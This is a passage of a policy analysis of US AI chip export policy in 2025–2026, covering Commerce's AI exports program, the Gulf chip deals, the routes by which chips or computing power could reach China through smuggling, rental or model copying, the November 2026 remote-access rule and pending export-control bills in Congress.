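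In November 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would give that title to more than two dozen American companies to help them sell abroad. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, published the same month, said the aim was to compete better with Chinese rivals. The title resembles "National Champion Enterprise" in the April notice, but Nvidia could not qualify as one because it is American. The number of companies also doesn't match the 33 packages or the 19 companies that lead them, so it is unclear whether the newspapers were describing the exports program or a separate honor.

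### What a designated package gets

Designation puts a package on a menu that American trade officials show to foreign buyers. The notice offers several kinds of help, each with a limit:

| A package may receive | Commerce does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for particular deals | That the government will advocate in any specific way, or that the buyer will choose the package |
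| Priority consideration when a deal needs an export license | That BIS will approve the license |
| Priority referral to federal financing agencies | Loans, insurance, technical assistance or any other support |
| A place at program events | That Commerce won't back a competitor, inside or outside the program |

Even the benefits in the left-hand column are conditional. A designated package gets "one or more" of them, when officials decide that it is in the American interest. The program's website promises more than the notice. It advertises "prioritized processing" of license applications and "priority access to federal financing", whereas the notice offers priority in referrals and leaves each financing agency to apply its own lending standards.

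Faster licensing is probably the most valuable benefit for a team that ships chips, since G42 and Humain waited six months for their first large approvals. It may be worth little to Salesforce, because a cloud company that serves foreign customers from American data centers has no chips to license. Such a company would gain mainly from introductions and the government's endorsement.

### From the launch to the first 33 packages

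The order gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program, and Commerce announced the launch on the last day, October 21, 2025, as Baker Botts reported, but applications were not yet open. A week later, Commerce published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) seeking public comment on how the program should work, including who should be allowed into a consortium, which foreign markets to pursue and what federal support would help. Comments were due on November 28. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, submitted its comments on December 13.

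The Department of Commerce opened the call for proposals on April 1, 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order (Department of Commerce, 2026). Teams had until June 30 to apply. On July 6, the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications.

Commerce had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. A complete proposal that arrived on the final day should have had an answer by about September 19. Commerce announced the first designations on November 16, roughly two months later. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since the 60 days start only when a proposal is complete. But Commerce had said it would consider proposals as they came in, and a team that filed a complete one in April would have waited about seven months for the announcement.

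The program was called the American AI Exports Program in July, but the November announcements call it the American SI Exports Program, after the "Super Intelligence" wording of Executive Order 14434. The office that receives applications became the National SI Center, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the "primary national gateway" for these exports. The five layers stayed the same. The new name covers Salesforce's business software as much as any frontier model, and it does not mean that the government is exporting machines more capable than people.

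The 33 packages equal about 42% of the applications. Commerce's list names 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one team, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. They also include the less familiar Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" and announced its selection the same day. Selection is not a contract, as IANS pointed out, and three weeks is too short a time to expect a large government purchase, so the lack of known sales by early December is weak evidence about the packages themselves. Still, sixteen months after the order, the program's only known result was the list of selected packages.

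### Whether the program leads to new sales

In June 2026, before Commerce had chosen anyone for the program, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". They want the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft, which would mean saving government help for deals where it serves a foreign-policy purpose.

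The April notice requires applicants to identify their foreign competitors in each target market. A proposal is stronger if American officials could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the intended customers as allied and partner countries.

But these are only preferences, and Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market. The four factors it weighs do not directly include whether a sale would happen without federal help. The choice of companies adds to the doubt about whether they need that help. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Such companies may still lose particular contracts to Chinese competitors, and a call from an ambassador could help in those cases, but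 a general endorsement of their products does not identify which contracts those are.

The government loses little money if it designates a package that needed no help, because designation commits no funds. The financing agencies decide later whether to support each deal, and can then ask whether private banks would have lent anyway. Unneeded designations are more likely to waste officials' time, especially at BIS. If dozens of large companies have priority for licenses, priority becomes less useful to each of them, and exporters outside the program may wait longer.

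The Commerce Department has mostly defended the program by explaining why exports matter. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in a March statement that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world" (Department of Commerce, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the program would ensure American systems "are deployed at scale around the world" (CyberScoop). Winter-Levy and Tawil could accept both statements, since they object to how the government selects deals and want to fix the program rather than end it.

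The 78 applications are better evidence in Commerce's favor. They show that companies think the government's support is worth applying for, but not that foreign customers want what they are offering. Companies could apply without having a buyer, and they can use the designation in their marketing even if the government makes no introductions.

Customers may differ on whether they want all five layers from one team. A government with few engineers might well prefer a single supplier responsible for making everything work. A richer or more experienced buyer often already has a cloud provider and its own data rules, and may want to avoid depending on one group of companies. Humain, for example, has arranged to get chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Armada's use of the word "sovereign" also suggests that some buyers want independence, since the industry uses the word for systems that a country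 can control itself.

Commerce seems to have doubts about the bundle too. The April notice requires a team to be able to supply every layer "even if any individual transaction later uses only a subset". On November 30, 2026, Commerce was due to open applications for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for one specific foreign deal and which need to cover only the layers it involves. This departs considerably from the order, which requires every proposal to include a full-stack package. It also addresses part of Winter-Levy and Tawil's objection, because officials will be dealing with a real buyer and can ask what federal help would change. If most sales come by this route, the program will resemble Commerce's usual help for American exporters, with faster access to licensing and finance officials.

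## How chips or computing power could reach China, and the dispute over the risk

Critics of the Gulf deals worry that chips, computing time or trained models will reach China despite the rules (leakage). They also worry that states with their own aims, beyond the reach of US law, will legally acquire great computing power (proliferation). A safeguard against leakage may do nothing to prevent proliferation. Even if G42 guarded every chip perfectly and never served a Chinese customer, Abu Dhabi could still have one of the world's largest AI clusters.

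Leakage to China has dominated the debate in Congress. On May 15, 2025, the day Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said on the Senate floor that the deal "could very well be dangerous", because nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked for guardrails that Washington could verify. Both were still pressing for tighter chip controls in November 2026, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

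### The worry about proliferation

Researchers have developed this argument further than legislators. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (2024) that Washington had to strike a balance in the Gulf, since refusing too much could push its rulers toward Beijing, while the United States could lose control if it conceded too much. Lennart Heim of RAND, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), treated the location of computing power as a security issue in itself, alongside smuggling.

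The argument starts with the Emirati government's control over the electricity, permits and staff visas of a data center in Abu Dhabi. The United States can punish an American operator under its own laws, but it can't use them to stop the host government from seizing a building. Host governments also gain bargaining power as American AI companies depend more on Gulf data centers. A host can also use its own share of the chips for surveillance or weapons research. Washington has already accepted this to some extent, since the July 2026 rule lets the Emirati defense ministry and armed forces buy advanced chips without a license.

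The best reply is that the United States still controls the supply. Chips become outdated within a few years and the replacements come from American companies, so a government that misused them would risk its next shipment. But cutting off shipments would take effect slowly, and a government in a crisis could still use the chips it had. The danger is small for now because so little computing capacity is running, but it would be much more serious if the UAE completed all 5 gigawatts.

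### Smuggling and resale

A smuggler typically buys servers through a company in a country where the sale looks legal, then sends them on to China under false papers. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the size of a hidden trade.

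The amounts in court cases are smaller but better documented. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, partly by relabeling them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said days after the 2025 Gulf tour that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

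The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Johnson, however, calls Megaspeed a Chinese company. If it had a Chinese parent, the chips would have required a license wherever the company took delivery.

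Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, blames the Commerce Department. In a letter published in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she wrote that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to restrict Megaspeed. She also cited press reports that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch. These are an opponent's accusations. But *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether chips were unlawfully rerouted, and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian companies.

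No chip licensed under the Gulf deals is publicly known to have reached China. The best-documented cases of chips reaching China come from outside the Gulf, mostly from Southeast Asia, although a source told Reuters in January 2025 that smugglers were also operating from the UAE. The lack of known cases under the Gulf deals is weak evidence that the risk is low, because few of the chips had been delivered and put into use by late 2026.

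David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that large installations are hard to steal from. At a conference in June 2025, Sacks mocked the idea of chips leaving in a briefcase: modern server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". An inspector could therefore check that they were still there. The arithmetic supports this. Nvidia packs 72 GB300s into a rack, so the 35,000 that Commerce authorized for G42 would fill about

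35,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 486 racks,

which a small team could count in a day. Counting works less well for the older eight-chip servers that smugglers have favored, and it requires a host that lets inspectors in.

Software could help count the chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). G42's cloud business and Humain both seem to fit that description. Nvidia gave no start date, and CSET puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but not two warehouses in the same city,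 and no location check reveals who is using a chip over the internet.

### Remote rental and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power legally instead of smuggling chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore sell a Chinese company time on Nvidia chips that the company could not lawfully receive.

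Chinese companies have sought computing power in other countries. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. That November, the newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, to a data center in Indonesia that was to serve a Shanghai company.

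The November 19 rule closes much of this route. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that it will supply "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, counted across data centers that operate as a linked whole. In GB300s, that is

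12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips,

or fewer than three racks. The requirement also covers later changes. If a Gulf data center takes delivery for local customers and decides a year afterwards to rent 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license at that point. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

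BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows, because it does not consider them the same security threat. These systems can run on the same chips as a large language model, so an inspector would need to see the customer's workload as well as its contract to know whether the exemption applied.

The rule's other new control, a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, covers countries where most buyers could get chips without a license. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and unapproved buyers in the UAE, already needed licenses, so the Gulf's omission doesn't show that BIS trusts it more. American companies are exempt from the requirement in the five countries, but BIS's summary mentions no such exemption from the remote-access control. Microsoft would therefore need to watch for Chinese customers at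 its UAE data centers too.

Both controls depend on sellers knowing who their customers are. BIS expects sellers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a Chinese company can rent through a local reseller or a new firm with a nominee owner. BIS can respond by cutting off an operator's future chips. It has also warned that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which would be a real threat to the UAE after its promotion to A:5.

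The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is odd for an agency to announce this about its own regulation, and the statement fits Cantwell's claim that other departments had to push Commerce to act.

### G42's Chinese ties, and models that leave as files

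Models and expertise are easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A dishonest employee, a hacker or a business partner with divided loyalties could copy it without removing any hardware.

This is why G42's history troubled Washington. The company had run COVID-19 testing with the Chinese genetics company BGI, used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 over its links with Chinese companies, including Huawei and BGI. G42 denied any connection to China's military.

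G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company "cannot work with both sides" and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Two months later, the newspaper reported that G42's investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings. Selling those holdings and removing Huawei equipment were costly steps, and they are better evidence of a break with China than a promise. But they don't bind the other companies that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, and G42's employees keep their knowledge and contacts.

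No public evidence shows that an American model has reached China through G42. But the legal protection is weak, because the repeal of the diffusion rule left no specific license requirement for model weights. A model running in Abu Dhabi is protected mostly by its American owner's security measures, along with whatever the agreements between the governments require.

### What the deals require, and who can check

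Commerce has described those requirements only in outline. In its announcement on Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the deal, like earlier ones in the region, has "rigorous security requirements" on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which oblige an operator to find out who its customers really are. BIS is to monitor compliance. The three requirements match the leak routes fairly well:

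| Leak route | Condition in the deals | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Limits on physical access | Staff help to remove chips between inspections |
| Remote rental | Limits on remote access, customer checks | A reseller hides the Chinese customer |
| Copying a model | Limits on physical and remote access | An authorized employee copies the file |

The public doesn't know how often American officials can inspect, whether they can arrive unannounced, whether they see customer lists or what the penalty is for a violation. Satellite photographs can show that a building exists, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its power use, but neither identifies its customers. A researcher who suspected that a Gulf operator was renting chips to a Chinese company would have to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a BIS disclosure.

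It is easier to keep chips and computing power from China when American companies operate the chips. Under the UAE deal as Reuters reported it, American operators would receive four-fifths of the chips, and in Qatar up to two-thirds. Defenders treat those shares as a central safeguard, with some reason, because Microsoft has far more to lose from a violation than an obscure reseller does, and Congress can question Microsoft's executives under oath. But the safeguard covers only the chips that American companies operate, and the Commerce Department has published no such split for Saudi Arabia.

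### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

Sacks and other officials also argued that excessive caution would backfire. They said Gulf states had the money and electricity to build AI data centers with or without American help, so they would buy from Huawei if Washington refused them chips. China would then gain customers, revenue and influence, and the United States would lose any say over security. The officials therefore considered it safer to sell American chips, even with imperfect monitoring, than to have the Gulf states use Chinese chips that Washington couldn't monitor at all.

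The argument needs Huawei to have chips to sell. In June 2025, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 12,480. The whole year's output would therefore equal

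200,000 × 12,480 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 41,600 GB300s.

The Commerce Department authorized a total of 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain on a single day that November. Huawei could not have matched that even by sending every chip it made to the Gulf.

Later forecasts gave the argument little support. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered older chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal.

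A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Kessler warned in the same testimony against taking comfort from Huawei's small output, because China was catching up. Beijing could also decide to supply a few prominent foreign customers, even if that left fewer chips for Chinese companies, and a government choosing suppliers for ten years will consider more than this year's production. Competition from Huawei is therefore a good reason not to shut the Gulf out for a decade, but it did not justify hurrying or accepting weaker security terms in 2025, when the buyers could not get so many chips anywhere else.

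### The January 2026 opening to China

On January 15, 2026, BIS eased its license review for some chip sales to China itself, which made both sides' arguments harder to make. The change covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait for chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

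That limit could be generous. For instance, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those would have the computing power of about 132,000 GB300s, nearly twice what Commerce authorized for G42 and Humain together in November 2025.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want chips outside China, with a strange result:

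| What a Chinese company wants | How BIS treats it |
|---|---|
| To buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai | Case-by-case review, if the seller meets the conditions |
| To buy the same H200s for a data center in Dubai | Presumption of denial |
| To rent 150 GB300s in Dubai, where the operator has no other Chinese customers | No license under the remote-access rule |
| To rent 1,000 GB300s there | Case-by-case review |

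The possible licensing of H200 sales to China weakens the Gulf deal critics' argument about older chips. It is hard to call a few thousand smuggled H200s a disaster when the government may license hundreds of thousands. The argument still holds for GB300s, which remain under a presumption of denial for China.

It is more awkward for defenders of the Gulf deals that the administration offers China computing power directly while they promise that strict conditions will keep Gulf computing power away from it. The direct sales may even help Huawei abroad, since every H200 that a Chinese company buys could free an Ascend chip for export. Defenders reply that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If so, it's less clear why those developers shouldn't also rent American chips in the Gulf, where Washington could at least monitor the data center.

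Nash reports that documents show the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies. But Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon settle part of this by law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed them for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal describes Scott's as the last approval that the sponsors needed, and summarizes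 the three:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced-chip sales.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
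- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, which bears on how many chips Huawei can eventually export.

None of the measures was law as of December 4. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text of the defense bill, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill. Lawmakers could still remove them. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act.

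The Chip Security Act would probably have its largest effect in the Gulf. Buyers there now face tracking because Nvidia or unpublished agreements require it, and those requirements could change without notice. A statute would set a minimum tracking requirement that a later administration couldn't quietly give up in negotiations.
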